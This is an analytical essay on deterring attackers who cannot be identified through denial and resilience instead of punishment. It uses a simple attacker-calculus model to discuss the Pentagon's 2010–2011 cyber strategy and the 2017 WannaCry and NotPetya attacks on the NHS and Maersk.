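# Denial and Resilience in Place of Punishment When the Attacker Cannot Be Identified

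## How deterrence works, and what changes when the attacker is unknown

Deterrence is the practice of dissuading people from an act by convincing them that they would lose more than they gain. Governments practised it long before 1945, but its best-known form is the Cold War threat of nuclear retaliation. If the victim of an attack cannot identify the attacker, it cannot retaliate, and an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to worry. Intruders in computer networks often hide their identity. Someone who released a pathogen might also stay hidden by letting the outbreak pass for a natural one, and the developer of an AI model that anyone can download may be unable to trace the people who misuse it. Many strategists have concluded that in such cases a state should rely less on retaliation and more on making attacks fail and recovering quickly from those that succeed. This view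 shaped the Pentagon's cyber strategy in 2010 and 2011.

The argument depends on a distinction that the American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew in a January 1959 monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. Deterrence by punishment means dissuading an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. Deterrence by denial means dissuading it by convincing the attacker that it will fail or gain little. Snyder had armies in mind. NATO could try to stop a Soviet invasion with troops who would hold the ground, or it could threaten to answer one with nuclear weapons. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) joined deterrence and defence in one framework. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, the Japanese colonel Aihito Yamashita quotes a passage in which Snyder says that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, whereas "Defense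 reduces the enemy's 'capability' to damage or deprive us." Punishment and denial are not completely separate, as Snyder warned, because an army that halts an invasion also kills some of the invaders.

For most of the Cold War, denial was less important than punishment because no country could mount an effective defence against a large nuclear attack. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye argues that this led people to treat deterrence and punishment as the same thing, and that the difficulty of identifying computer attackers brought denial back into discussion. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, also attribute the revival to the fact that denial does not need the transparency that attribution requires, and that the forces that support it remain useful for defence if deterrence fails.

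Hardening means making a target more difficult to attack successfully, for example by fixing software flaws or controlling who can enter a building. Resilience is the ability to keep working during an attack and recover quickly afterward. Nye's examples range from expensive measures, such as stockpiling spare generators and transformers, to cheap ones, such as teaching sailors to navigate by the stars in case they lose satellite positioning. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on the answer.

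### The attacker's calculation

Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, breaks an attacker's decision into four parts: the benefits of attacking, the probability of obtaining them, the costs the defender will impose, and the attacker's estimate of the probability that the defender will impose them. Two changes fit this scheme to the anonymous attacker. The attacker's own outlay goes in as a separate cost, and the probability of punishment splits into the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and the chance that it then retaliates. (An older formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, has only a single probability of retaliation.) An attack is then worthwhile if

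**p·B > C + q·r·P**

where

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds;
- B is the benefit of success to the attacker;
- C is the cost of preparing and carrying out the attack;
- q is the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker;
- r is the chance that the victim retaliates once it has identified the attacker;
- P is the penalty, meaning the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker.

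The left side is the attacker's expected gain, and the right side is the expected cost. With the invented values p = 0.6, B = 100, C = 10, r = 0.5 and P = 200, the expected gain is 60. If the victim has a 60% chance of identifying the attacker (q = 0.6), the expected cost is 10 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 70, so the attacker would lose 10 on average and does not attack. If that chance falls to 10%, the expected cost drops to 20 and the attacker would gain 40 on average, even though the victim's weapons and resolve are unchanged. With these values, deterrence by punishment stops working once q falls below 0.5.

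Threatening a larger penalty may not help. At q = 0.1 the penalty would have to exceed 1,000, five times the original, to deter the attack. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, cites the RAND analyst Martin Libicki's argument that the larger the penalty for a single cyberattack, the more likely others are to see it as disproportionate, and the less credible the threat becomes. In the terms above, r falls as P rises. If a fivefold penalty cut r from 0.5 to 0.1, r × P would be unchanged and the defender would gain nothing.

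There is also some evidence that the inequality overstates the effect of heavy penalties. In the formula, doubling q has the same effect as doubling P, but research on crime suggests that people do not respond to them equally. Uribe and colleagues report that more certain punishment improves deterrence and that more severe punishment does not. Tyler (2024), reviewing a large literature, finds that people's estimates of the risk often, though not always, significantly affect how frequently they break rules. These findings concern individuals facing police and courts, and a government that orders a sabotage operation may reason differently. It may not even reason as one body. Nye gives the example of Iran, where the Revolutionary Guards and the foreign ministry could hold quite different views of an acceptable risk. To the extent that the crime findings do carry over, a low q is harder to offset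 with a larger P than the formula implies.

### Unknown, known too late, known but unprovable

A low chance of punishment can have different causes, and "the attribution problem" is a loose name for all of them.

Sometimes the victim does not know who attacked, and q is close to zero. An intruder can route an attack through servers in several countries, hire a proxy, or plant clues that point to somebody else. Even after finding the machine, the victim still has to learn who was at the keyboard, who gave the order, and whether the damage was intentional.

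In other cases the victim identifies the attacker, but late. When thieves stole 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many observers blamed Russia. By 2015, as Nye recounts, the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Retaliating against Russia before then would have hit the wrong party and left the gang unpunished, which is why q includes only correct identifications. Delay presumably weakens deterrence even when the identification is correct. Uribe and colleagues assume this but add that nobody knows how fast the deterrent effect decays.

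The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures posed a third kind of problem. The US government had traced the attack to North Korea but at first avoided fully disclosing how it knew, and many technical experts were openly sceptical. Their doubts eased after a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source of intelligence. In a case like this, q is high within the government and r is the weak point, because a state that wants to retaliate may need to convince its own public and its allies that it has the right culprit. Better forensics would not have solved Washington's problem, because showing its evidence would still have meant exposing intelligence sources.

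Glaser thinks analysts have exaggerated the attribution problem. A state that attacks another country's economy usually wants something, such as a concession in a crisis. To get it, the state has to make a demand and offer some assurance that the attacks will stop, which reveals its identity. An attack on military systems will most likely come during a crisis or a war, when the likely attacker is obvious. Uribe and colleagues conjecture that the more severe an attack is, the fewer actors are capable of it, so the worst attacks should also be the easiest to attribute. They draw this as a curve but call it notional, and they expect the number of actors capable of severe attacks to grow.

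Glaser's argument is persuasive for coercion between governments. It does not cover attackers who make no demands, such as thieves, spies, hackers seeking a challenge, or a third party who strikes during a crisis between others, hoping the victim will blame its opponent and escalate. Glaser acknowledges these cases but thinks most of them pose no great danger to vital security interests. That judgement holds only while attackers without political demands lack the means to do great damage.

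### What denial and resilience must achieve

If q is stuck at 0.1 and the attacker expects a net gain of 40, the defender can try to change the other terms.

| Situation | Expected gain, p·B | Expected cost, C + q·r·P | Net result for attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good attribution (q = 0.6) | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Poor attribution (q = 0.1) | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Poor attribution; hardening cuts p to 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
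| Poor attribution; resilience cuts B to about 33 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor attribution; attack is free (C = 0); hardening cuts p to 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Poor attribution; p = 0.4, B = 70, C = 20 | 28 | 30 | −2 |

Hardening alone has to push the chance of success below 0.2, a third of its starting value. Resilience alone has to reduce the value of a successful attack to less than about 33, also a third. Combining measures requires a smaller change in each. In the last row, the defender cuts the chance of success by a third and the benefit by less than that, and doubles the attacker's costs. Doubling the costs may be realistic, because most hardening both lowers the chance of success and raises the attacker's costs, for example by forcing an intruder to spend weeks getting in. Nye describes this as chewing up the attacker's time and resources.

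These changes work even against an attacker nobody can identify. If hardening cuts p by 0.1, the attacker's expected gain falls by 10 whether q is 0.9 or zero. Nye writes that deterrence by denial is "indifferent to attribution", and this is the core of the case for relying on it. But the defender needs more denial when attribution is poor. In the example, the attacker already stays away at p = 0.6 when attribution is good, but when it is poor the defender must cut p to 0.2 to make up for the weaker threat of punishment.

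Denial must be most effective when attacking costs almost nothing, because an adversary may then try an attack that will probably fail. Glaser regards cyber attack as essentially costless. In the table, p must then fall below 0.1. If q is also zero, the right side of the inequality is zero and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. Glaser's partial answer is to combine denial with threats of punishment, which makes deterrence depend on q again.

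An attacker can also suffer consequences without being identified. If the victim publishes the code used in an attack, software makers can patch the flaw, and the attacker loses a tool that may have been expensive. Interdependence can have a similar effect, which Nye calls entanglement, because an attacker whose own economy would suffer from the damage is harmed even if no one identifies it.

How much resilience reduces the attacker's benefit, B, depends on what the attacker wants. It reduces the benefit of disruption, since an outage that lasts an hour is worth less to the attacker than one that lasts a month. It does much less against theft, because a spy who has copied a file still has it however quickly the victim restores its systems. According to Nye, most serious computer intrusions are espionage.

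Denial also works better against some attackers than others. Nye argues that good defences can stop most attempts by unsophisticated users, but that some operations by a major power's military or intelligence agencies will get through nearly any defence. If Uribe and colleagues are right that the most capable attackers are also the easiest to identify, denial and punishment partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and the hardest attacker to deter is one who is highly capable and can't be identified.

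Denial can also undermine punishment. Snyder thought that some conventional forces in Europe made the American nuclear threat more believable, because Soviet troops could not seize territory before Washington had time to react. A very large conventional force would have made the threat less believable, since Moscow could read it as a sign that the United States hoped never to use its nuclear weapons. This risk is smaller where retaliation is already improbable, because the threat has less credibility to lose.

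### Deterrent effect and protective effect

Every quantity in the inequality is the attacker's estimate, so what the defender has built affects the decision only as far as the attacker sees it and believes it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), wrote that deterrence means influencing an enemy's intentions, and that the hardest part is communicating one's own. Denial has an advantage here because, as Zilincik and Sweijs point out, a state can display its defences through exercises and demonstrations more easily than it can prove that it is willing to punish after the fact. The advantage is smaller in computer networks, where showing in detail how a system is protected helps the next intruder plan around it.

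Nye cites Pearl Harbor as a case where strength failed to deter. In 1941 the United States had an enormous capacity to recover from a surprise attack, but Japan misjudged that capacity and attacked. Uribe and colleagues draw the lesson that having resilient systems is not enough to deter. They think attackers may learn over time that the systems are resilient, as attempts fail or accomplish little, but the defender has to absorb some attacks first.

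A defence can be worth having even if it deters nobody. Take the attacker with poor attribution again, and suppose that hardening halves the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3. The expected gain is now 30 against a cost of 20, so the attack still goes ahead. But about 30 of every 100 such attacks now succeed, instead of 60. The harm that a defence prevents or limits in this way, whether or not it dissuades anyone, is its protective effect. This effect doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is or on what the attacker believes. Uribe and colleagues note that the same measures also protect systems against malfunctions, human error, natural disasters and solar storms. Deterrence without protection is also possible, since a bluff about strong defences may keep attackers away until one of them tests it.

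Deterrence is harder to measure than protection or recovery. An investigator can count the machines that an attack failed to infect, or the hours a hospital took to reopen, but an attack that never happened leaves no such trace. Nye cautions that crediting deterrence in any particular case requires carefully reconstructing what would otherwise have happened. If attacks on a system subside after it is hardened, the attackers may have moved to a weaker target or a different method, which is known as displacement. The system's owner would see this as a deterrent success, even though total harm may have barely changed.

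## The Pentagon's cyber strategy of 2010 and 2011

The Pentagon adopted the case for denial after a breach of its own networks. In the autumn of 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, began spreading through US military systems, including classified ones. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the breach in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that it began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Code that a foreign intelligence agency had placed on the drive copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, spread undetected and opened a route for sending data to servers under foreign control. Lynn called this the most significant breach ever of US military computers, and the clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, a turning point in American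 cyber defence.

*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reported that some of the people who cleaned up the worm were less sure who was behind it. Some officers had wanted to strike back, but months later the forensic work was still going on and had settled nothing. One officer said that Russian hackers had used the code before, and added, "But who knows?" The worm, agent.btz, was a variant of a three-year-old program that the security firm Symantec rated in its lowest risk category. Administrators could contain it by banning flash drives or by switching off the Windows feature that automatically runs programs stored on them. The classified networks had so little connection to the public internet that the spies, if there were any, may never have been able to collect what the worm found. Lynn told Shachtman that the worm was "tied to a foreign intelligence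 service", but would not name the service or say whether the United States had retaliated.

The clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. So the breach that prompted the new strategy involved both uncertain attribution and a failure of ordinary hardening, and the military could have fixed the hardening without identifying the attacker.

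### Libicki's doubts about retaliation

By the time Lynn's article appeared, the US Air Force already had a long study of whether threats of retaliation could protect computer networks. That RAND monograph, *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (Libicki, 2009), uses "deterrence" to mean only punishment and counts denial as defence. It deals mainly with answering one cyberattack with another, and it lists nine questions that barely arise with nuclear weapons. Libicki considered three of them critical: whether the victim knows who attacked it, whether it can damage something the attacker values, and whether it can do so repeatedly.

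Libicki asked who has to believe the attribution. The victim must, and so must other countries unless the retaliation is secret. The attacker must believe it too. Attackers usually know what they have done, but a state that has been attacking for years alongside several others will ask, when it is finally hit, why it was singled out and why now. It may decide that the real cause was a trade dispute or a quarrel inside the other government, and conclude that stopping its attacks would not protect it. In that case, even a correct identification fails to deter.

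Retaliating against the wrong party gives the victim a second enemy and teaches everyone else that innocence is no protection. The harsher the retaliation a state threatens, the more a third party can also gain by framing a rival. Libicki's main example was Estonia, where in 2007 thousands of hijacked computers flooded government and bank websites after the authorities moved a Russian war memorial. Many people blamed Moscow. Two years later there was still no solid evidence that the Russian state had taken part, and the courts had convicted one man, an Estonian of Russian descent. If Estonia had retaliated against the Russian government at the time, it would have acted on a suspicion that nobody has since proved in public.

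Even against the right target, a retaliator cannot be confident about the damage. The same attack can produce different results on the same test range because computers are always changing state, and the victim's administrators may repair things faster than expected. Libicki thought the worst outcome for the retaliator would be to announce a counterstrike, carry it out and find that nobody noticed. A strike can also cripple other systems and start an escalation. A government also cannot safely name its target in advance, because the owner would then protect or unplug it.

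Repeated retaliation is difficult because a cyberattack exploits a flaw and, in doing so, reveals it. Once the victim has patched the flaw, the retaliator needs another, so each act of retaliation tends to weaken the threat of the next. The original attacker has the same problem, because its targets also learn from each attack and become harder to hit. Libicki inferred that defence would gain in importance relative to retaliation the longer an exchange went on, which is an argument for denial even when the attacker can be identified.

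A policy of retaliation could also weaken a country's defences and its resilience. If a government treats cyberattacks as acts of war, a power company that neglected its security can present a blackout as something like a natural disaster and avoid paying for it, so it has less reason to harden its systems. Fear of retaliation may lead attackers to erase their traces more carefully, and defenders use those traces to work out what to repair.

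Libicki also saw ways in which defence could support punishment. Good defences shut out less skilled intruders, which narrows the list of suspects when someone does get in. A state that can absorb a counterattack can also threaten retaliation more believably. In the attacker's inequality, hardening may raise q and r while it lowers p. Snyder's warning that strong defences can undermine a threat of punishment seems to matter less here than it did in Cold War Europe.

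### Lynn's argument in *Foreign Affairs*

Lynn reached a similar view of retaliation with a shorter argument. He wrote that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally does not come with a return address. Finding the sender may take months of forensic work, if it succeeds at all. The sender may be a terrorist group with no assets worth striking. Attacks often come from servers that intruders have taken over in neutral countries, so a response may have unintended consequences. It is also often unclear what counts as an attack, since many intrusions are closer to espionage than to war.

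These obstacles affect different parts of the attacker's calculation. The missing return address and slow forensics lower q, the chance of correct identification. The neutral servers and the blurred line between spying and war mostly lower r, the chance that a government will act once it has identified the culprit. A group with nothing to lose has a P close to zero, so even perfect attribution would not make it vulnerable to retaliation. Better forensics would therefore have solved only part of Lynn's problem. His case for denial rests on more than the missing "return address", and it would still hold if governments became much better at tracing attackers.

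He concluded that deterrence would have to rest "more on denying any benefit to attackers than on imposing costs through retaliation". He doubted that arms control could help, because without attribution nobody could verify that a country was complying. He suggested public health or law enforcement as better models for international rules.

Lynn went further than Libicki, who had written about defence. By writing about deterrence, Lynn claimed that the Pentagon's defences deterred attacks as well as protecting against them.

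### The strategy of July 2011

On 14 July 2011 the Pentagon published its first unified strategy for computer networks. According to PBS's *Quick Take* (2011), the strategy dealt mainly with protecting networks, although some people had expected it to equate cyberattacks with acts of war. In *Remarks on the Department of Defense Cyber Strategy*, a speech at the National Defense University in Washington, Lynn (2011) said the "overriding emphasis" was on denying the benefit of an attack.

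The strategy had five pillars. The Pentagon would treat cyberspace as an operational domain, organising, training and equipping forces for it as for land, sea, air and space. It would adopt new methods of defending its own networks, help the Department of Homeland Security and private companies protect critical infrastructure, and build shared defences with allies. It would also pay for technology that would reduce the attacker's advantage.

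Most of the hardening came under the second pillar. It began with what the Department of Defense (2011) called cyber hygiene, meaning up-to-date software, sensible configuration and careful users, which it believed could deal with most vulnerabilities and malicious acts. Agent.btz fits that estimate well. The next step was active cyber defence, in which scanners at the points where military networks meet the open internet used warnings from US intelligence to detect and block malicious code automatically. The National Security Agency had pioneered these systems. Lynn expected some intruders to get past them, so the military would also hunt for intruders on its own networks.

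Libicki had used "active defence" to mean automatically targeting the computers an attack seems to come from. He warned that an attacker could make the attack appear to come from a mosque, an ally or a machine inside the victim's own system. The Pentagon used the term for defences on its own networks. These could work without identifying who had sent the code, and a mistake would not affect a third party's computers.

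To build resilience, the Department of Defense told its forces to operate "with a presumption of breach". War games and exercises would include red teams, specialists who play the attacker. Units would practise working for long periods with degraded networks. If a network failed, the military would isolate the damage, draw on spare capacity or move the network's work to another system.

The third pillar reflected the military's dependence on infrastructure it did not own. Lynn said that civilian sources supplied 99% of the military's electricity and that 90% of its voice and internet traffic travelled over private networks. Defence contractors were a particular worry, since intruders had taken 24,000 files in a single intrusion that March. Under a voluntary pilot scheme, the government gave a handful of these companies, or their internet providers, classified information about threats and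 advice on how to use it. The companies and providers blocked the threats themselves, and the government did not monitor their traffic. Lynn reported that the scheme had already stopped intrusions at some of the companies, but he gave no number and said that evaluation had only begun.

The department also committed half a billion dollars to research, partly to let computers work on data while it stays encrypted. Lynn told reporters that an intruder who broke into such a network would still have to decrypt the data, "a much, much harder problem" (Parrish, 2011, *Lynn: Cyber Strategy's Thrust Is Defensive*). The encryption research was aimed at theft, which resilience does little to discourage. Encryption makes a copied file less useful, which lowers B for the most common kind of intrusion at the time.

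### What Lynn left to punishment

Parrish also reports that Lynn told journalists retaliation is an ineffective strategy because attacks are difficult to trace. Lynn was more careful in the speech itself, where he said that the United States could not rely on the threat of retaliation alone, and that it reserved the right to answer a serious cyberattack with a proportional military response at a time and place of its choosing.

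Lynn also thought punishment still deterred the most capable attackers. In 2011 almost only states had sophisticated tools, and he judged the risk of discovery and response too great for any major nation to launch a destructive attack on the United States. A small q can still deter if P is a war with the United States and the threat is believable. Libicki's objection that very large penalties look disproportionate is weaker when the original attack has itself killed people or wrecked infrastructure. A few months before the speech, Solomon's *Cyberdeterrence between Nation-States* (2011) recommended much the same approach, with threats of punishment for cyberattacks that do as much damage as an armed attack, and more reliance on denial because slow attribution weakens those threats.

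It is hard to know whether Lynn was right about the major states. Libicki had noted in 2009 that no state had yet seriously and successfully attacked the United States through its networks. He thought an unspoken threat of retaliation might already have been deterring other states, or they might simply have lacked the ability or a pressing reason to attack.

Lynn treated terrorist groups and rogue states separately. They had few assets to threaten and were more willing to provoke, and he assumed that a terrorist group with destructive tools would use them with little hesitation. The most malicious actors did not yet have the most harmful tools, but he expected them to eventually. The country therefore had "a window of opportunity—of uncertain length" in which to strengthen its defences.

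Writers on AI policy later called this kind of interval an adaptation buffer, the time after a few actors gain a capability and before it becomes widely available, when defences can be built. The idea returned in 2026 with Project Glasswing, an effort to repair software before a new level of AI hacking ability spread. In Lynn's version, the threat of punishment worked for the moment because the people with the best tools also had the most to lose. He wanted denial in place before the tools reached people with nothing to lose. If that is the argument, the strategy depended more on a forecast of who would attack later than on attribution being impossible in 2011.

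### Denial where the attacker has the advantage

Lynn had also written that "the offense has the upper hand" in cyberspace, and that the government's ability to defend its networks always lags behind its adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in them. The same imbalance had ruled out denial against a large nuclear attack. If attackers can nearly always get in, their probability of success, p, stays high and denial ought to fail here too. Lynn seemed to have shown that neither punishment nor denial would deter cyberattacks.

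He argued that the attacker's advantage defeats only a fixed defence. He compared relying on firewalls to relying on the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, and called for speed and constant adjustment, as in mobile warfare. The defender would block what it could at the network's boundary, then look for and remove whatever got through.

A simple calculation gives this some support. In the invented example used earlier, 60 of every 100 attacks succeed, and when attribution is poor, attacking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 20 do. If scanners at the boundary stop half of the 60, the remaining 30 still make attacking worthwhile. If hunters then catch half of those 30 before the intruders achieve anything, only 15 succeed and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The two layers are enough together, though neither would be alone and the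 attacker keeps its advantage at each.

The calculation assumes that an intruder who evades the scanners is no harder to hunt than any other, but such an intruder is probably harder to hunt. If hunters catch only one in five of the intruders who get through, 24 attacks succeed and the attacker is back in profit. The scanners also relied partly on recognising previously seen code. Reuters reported in 2011, in an article carried by Dawn, that new and more potent versions of agent.btz were still appearing on US networks three years after the original. And if an attempt costs the attacker nothing, as Glaser assumed, even 15 successes in 100 are too many.

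Solomon argued that defences "do not have to completely prevent penetration" so long as critical systems can keep working through repeated attacks. The defender's aim is then to reduce B, the attacker's benefit. This is probably the best reading of Lynn's phrase "denying the benefit", and it allows for an attacker who usually gets in. It works against an enemy who wants to paralyse the armed forces at the start of a war, but not against one who wants the plans of an aircraft, at least until the encryption research succeeds. Solomon accepted that the United States could not credibly deter probing or the collection of intelligence.

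The attacker's advantage may not be permanent. According to Libicki, at the levels of attack seen in 2009, an extra dollar spent on offence forced the defender to spend far more than a dollar to restore the same level of security. He thought the attacker's returns might flatten out at higher levels, but acknowledged that nobody knew what the curves looked like there. Every intruder uses a path that the system itself provides, and owners can close those paths. If an electricity company makes it impossible to change its grid's settings from outside, for example, no amount of outside hacking will change them. Lynn similarly traced the advantage to the internet's designers, who had put openness ahead of security, and he hoped that the country could engineer its way out of the worst vulnerabilities over a generation.

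These arguments make the strategy defensible as a plan for limiting harm and as a long-term effort to lower p. It is much less convincing as deterrence in 2011 against a capable foreign intelligence service, which could tolerate frequent failure and mainly wanted to copy information. Lynn said that military networks were better defended than before, though he gave no figures, and he admitted that existing countermeasures had not stopped the loss of sensitive information from contractors. An unknown intruder had recently compromised the National Defense University's website. The strategy also relied on speed, yet Lynn wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the Pentagon took an average of 81 months to get a new computer system running after Congress first funded it.

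Defence against less capable attackers was more promising, because much of the attackers' advantage came from unpatched machines and careless settings. Six years later, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya exposed how many of these weaknesses remained in civilian networks. Later US doctrine moved part of the effort outside American networks, to disrupt attackers where they operate.

### Whether attackers notice

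Resilience deters only attackers who know about it, so Solomon described in 2011 how a defender could advertise it. The defender could release selected information, hold open exercises in which units fight on with damaged systems, make its security improvements obvious, and find and fix flaws quickly after every probe. Attackers might then doubt that their best tools would work when needed, and fear that a failed attack would make their other threats less believable.

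The Pentagon displayed some of its resilience by publishing its strategy and promising exercises with red teams. *The Null Hypothesis*, an unsigned discussion note on a Columbia University website, written in 2015 or later, argues that resilience adds to deterrence only if other countries see the results, and that they may draw the wrong conclusion. They may wonder why the United States needed the protection, or suspect that it was preparing an attack and expected one in return. The note suggests that the way to show resilience may be to prove that the armed forces can operate when their computers fail, rather than that the computers will survive.

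Concealment can serve the same purpose. Libicki advised that a military hit by a major cyberattack should first find out whether a physical attack was coming and then, before finishing repairs, make the damage look minor. An enemy waiting to exploit the confusion might then hold back, whether or not the systems were resilient.

Lynn told Shachtman that he had discussed the Pentagon's 2008 breach publicly to draw attention to the policies that followed it. But foreign governments could also learn from Shachtman's report, which appeared at about the same time as Lynn's article, that the US military had spent 14 months dealing with a worm in the lowest risk category.

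## WannaCry and NotPetya: the computer worms of 2017

The Pentagon said in 2011 that good cyber hygiene would deal with most malicious acts. The two worms that hit civilian networks in 2017 were a test of that belief. Both could spread through the same flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing, and Microsoft had released a fix before either worm appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the fix |
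| 17 March | NHS Digital, which runs IT for England's National Health Service (NHS), tells hospitals to install it |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes a tool that exploits the flaw |
| 28 April | NHS Digital repeats its alert |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide; a researcher disables it that evening |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |
| December 2017 | The United States blames North Korea for WannaCry |
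| 15 February 2018 | Britain and the United States blame the Russian military for NotPetya |

Most analysts think EternalBlue, the exploit both worms used, came from the US National Security Agency. The members of the Shadow Brokers, the group that leaked it, remain publicly unidentified, so nobody could be punished for the leak that led to the attacks.

### What WannaCry did to English hospitals

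WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer and demanded a ransom. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reports that the worm reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It also details the damage in England, where the worm locked devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and at 603 other NHS organisations, 595 of them family doctors' practices. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients and, as far as the Department of Health knew, none of them paid the ransom. After the report, the department estimated the cost at £92 million.

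Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because no central advice reached them in time, and others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. Staff did not know who was in charge, and some reported the attack to the police. They worked with pen and paper and communicated through WhatsApp. Poor preparation and dependence on infected trusts disrupted more trusts than the worm did directly.

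Hardening would have stopped almost all of WannaCry's spread through the NHS. Every infected NHS organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, and NHS Digital told the National Audit Office that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched machines. *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, as calling the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and preventable with basic IT security.

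A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, limited the damage on the evening of 12 May, independently of the hospitals' defences. WannaCry checked a particular web address before locking a machine, and when Hutchins registered that address, new copies stopped. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, which NHS England thinks is because the worm reached them earlier in the day.

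### Why the fix was missing

Hospitals had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before the attack. The fix was free for Windows 7, which most of the infected NHS machines ran. Installing it still takes work, because staff must test it against the hospital's other software and take machines out of use while they restart. Large organisations have more to test. Some trusts told the National Audit Office that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to look after, and 23 of the 34 infected trusts had more staff than the median trust.

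Old equipment was a smaller problem and a harder one. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical devices still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing fixes. Some were MRI scanners with the old system built in, which only the manufacturer could update, and the manufacturers' support was often poor. A hospital could disconnect such a scanner from its network, but then staff had to move the results by hand. (Microsoft issued a fix for XP immediately after the attack.)

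Nobody was responsible for making sure hospitals acted on the warnings. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and all of them had failed, but it could not order a trust to do anything. The department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the alerts until 12 May, when officials set one up after the worm had struck and asked trusts to report by midnight. The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, though the inspectors who rated the leaders had not looked closely at computer security.

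### Why each organisation spends too little

Each hospital also had a weak incentive, because part of the benefit of a secure network goes to other people. Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose ten hospitals exchange records and test results. Securing a hospital's computers costs £80,000 a year. An unsecured hospital has a 50% chance each year of an infection, which would cost it £100,000 and cost each of the other nine £10,000 in delayed results and diverted patients. A secured hospital never catches the worm. These numbers are invented, and give the following expected annual cost to a single hospital:

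| What the hospitals do | Security | Own infection | Others' infections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten neglect security | £0 | £50,000 | £45,000 | £95,000 |
| All ten pay for security | £80,000 | £0 | £0 | £80,000 |
| This one pays, nine neglect | £80,000 | £0 | £45,000 | £125,000 |
| This one neglects, nine pay | £0 | £50,000 | £0 | £50,000 |

A hospital saves £30,000 by neglecting its security, whatever the others do. If all ten neglect it, each pays £95,000, instead of the £80,000 each would pay if all ten maintained it. A well-informed and competent manager would also choose neglect, so training and warnings alone would not change the outcome. A subsidy or a fine of more than £30,000 per hospital would change it, as would a regulator with the power to require better security. Libicki's negligent power company is a related case because somebody else bears part of the cost of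 its negligence.

Private companies may have no common funder that could impose such a solution. The NHS did, because taxpayers fund every trust, and the Department of Health could have made trusts take into account the harm they do to each other. It had told them in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP, but in the example's terms it had not subsidised security or fined neglect enough.

### NotPetya and the limits of patching

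NotPetya began when attackers took control of the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used by firms doing business in Ukraine. Companies that installed its updates promptly, as security advice recommends, received the worm from a supplier they trusted. It looked like ransomware, but its purpose was to destroy. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the security firm ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine. The rest reached companies and governments around the world. Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) reports that the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and put the damage at billions of dollars. Press accounts often give $10 billion.

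The best-documented victim is the Danish shipping company Maersk. Its technology chief, Adam Banks, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) that Maersk had installed Microsoft's fix. But the worm could also spread in other ways, including by using stolen login credentials. The day before the attack, an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged on to the server that ran M.E.Doc, and the worm stole the administrator's credentials from that server. It infected 55,000 users' machines and 7,000 servers in seven minutes.

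Other kinds of hardening would have limited the damage. Banks had previously worked in the payments industry, where administrators received their powers only for a specific task and a limited time. He guesses that the same rule at Maersk would have held the infection to 400 or 500 machines, under 1% of the actual number. He had since introduced the rule himself, so he was not a neutral judge, but the mechanism is plausible. In The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, Maersk's head of security, Andy Powell, says that the company could not have stopped the attack but could have contained it better. Gavin Ashton, who worked in Maersk's IT security at the time, objects to the fatalism that such statements can encourage. Graham Cluley's *The inside story of the Maersk NotPetya ransomware attack* quotes him arguing that even if a breach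 is certain to happen eventually, that is no excuse for failing to "put up a damn good fight".

In November 2018, Banks said, a program related to NotPetya called Bad Rabbit infected a Maersk employee's computer in Russia. By then the company had software that automatically disconnected suspicious machines, and the infection spread no further. Banks accepted that the circumstances were not identical to those of the 2017 attack.

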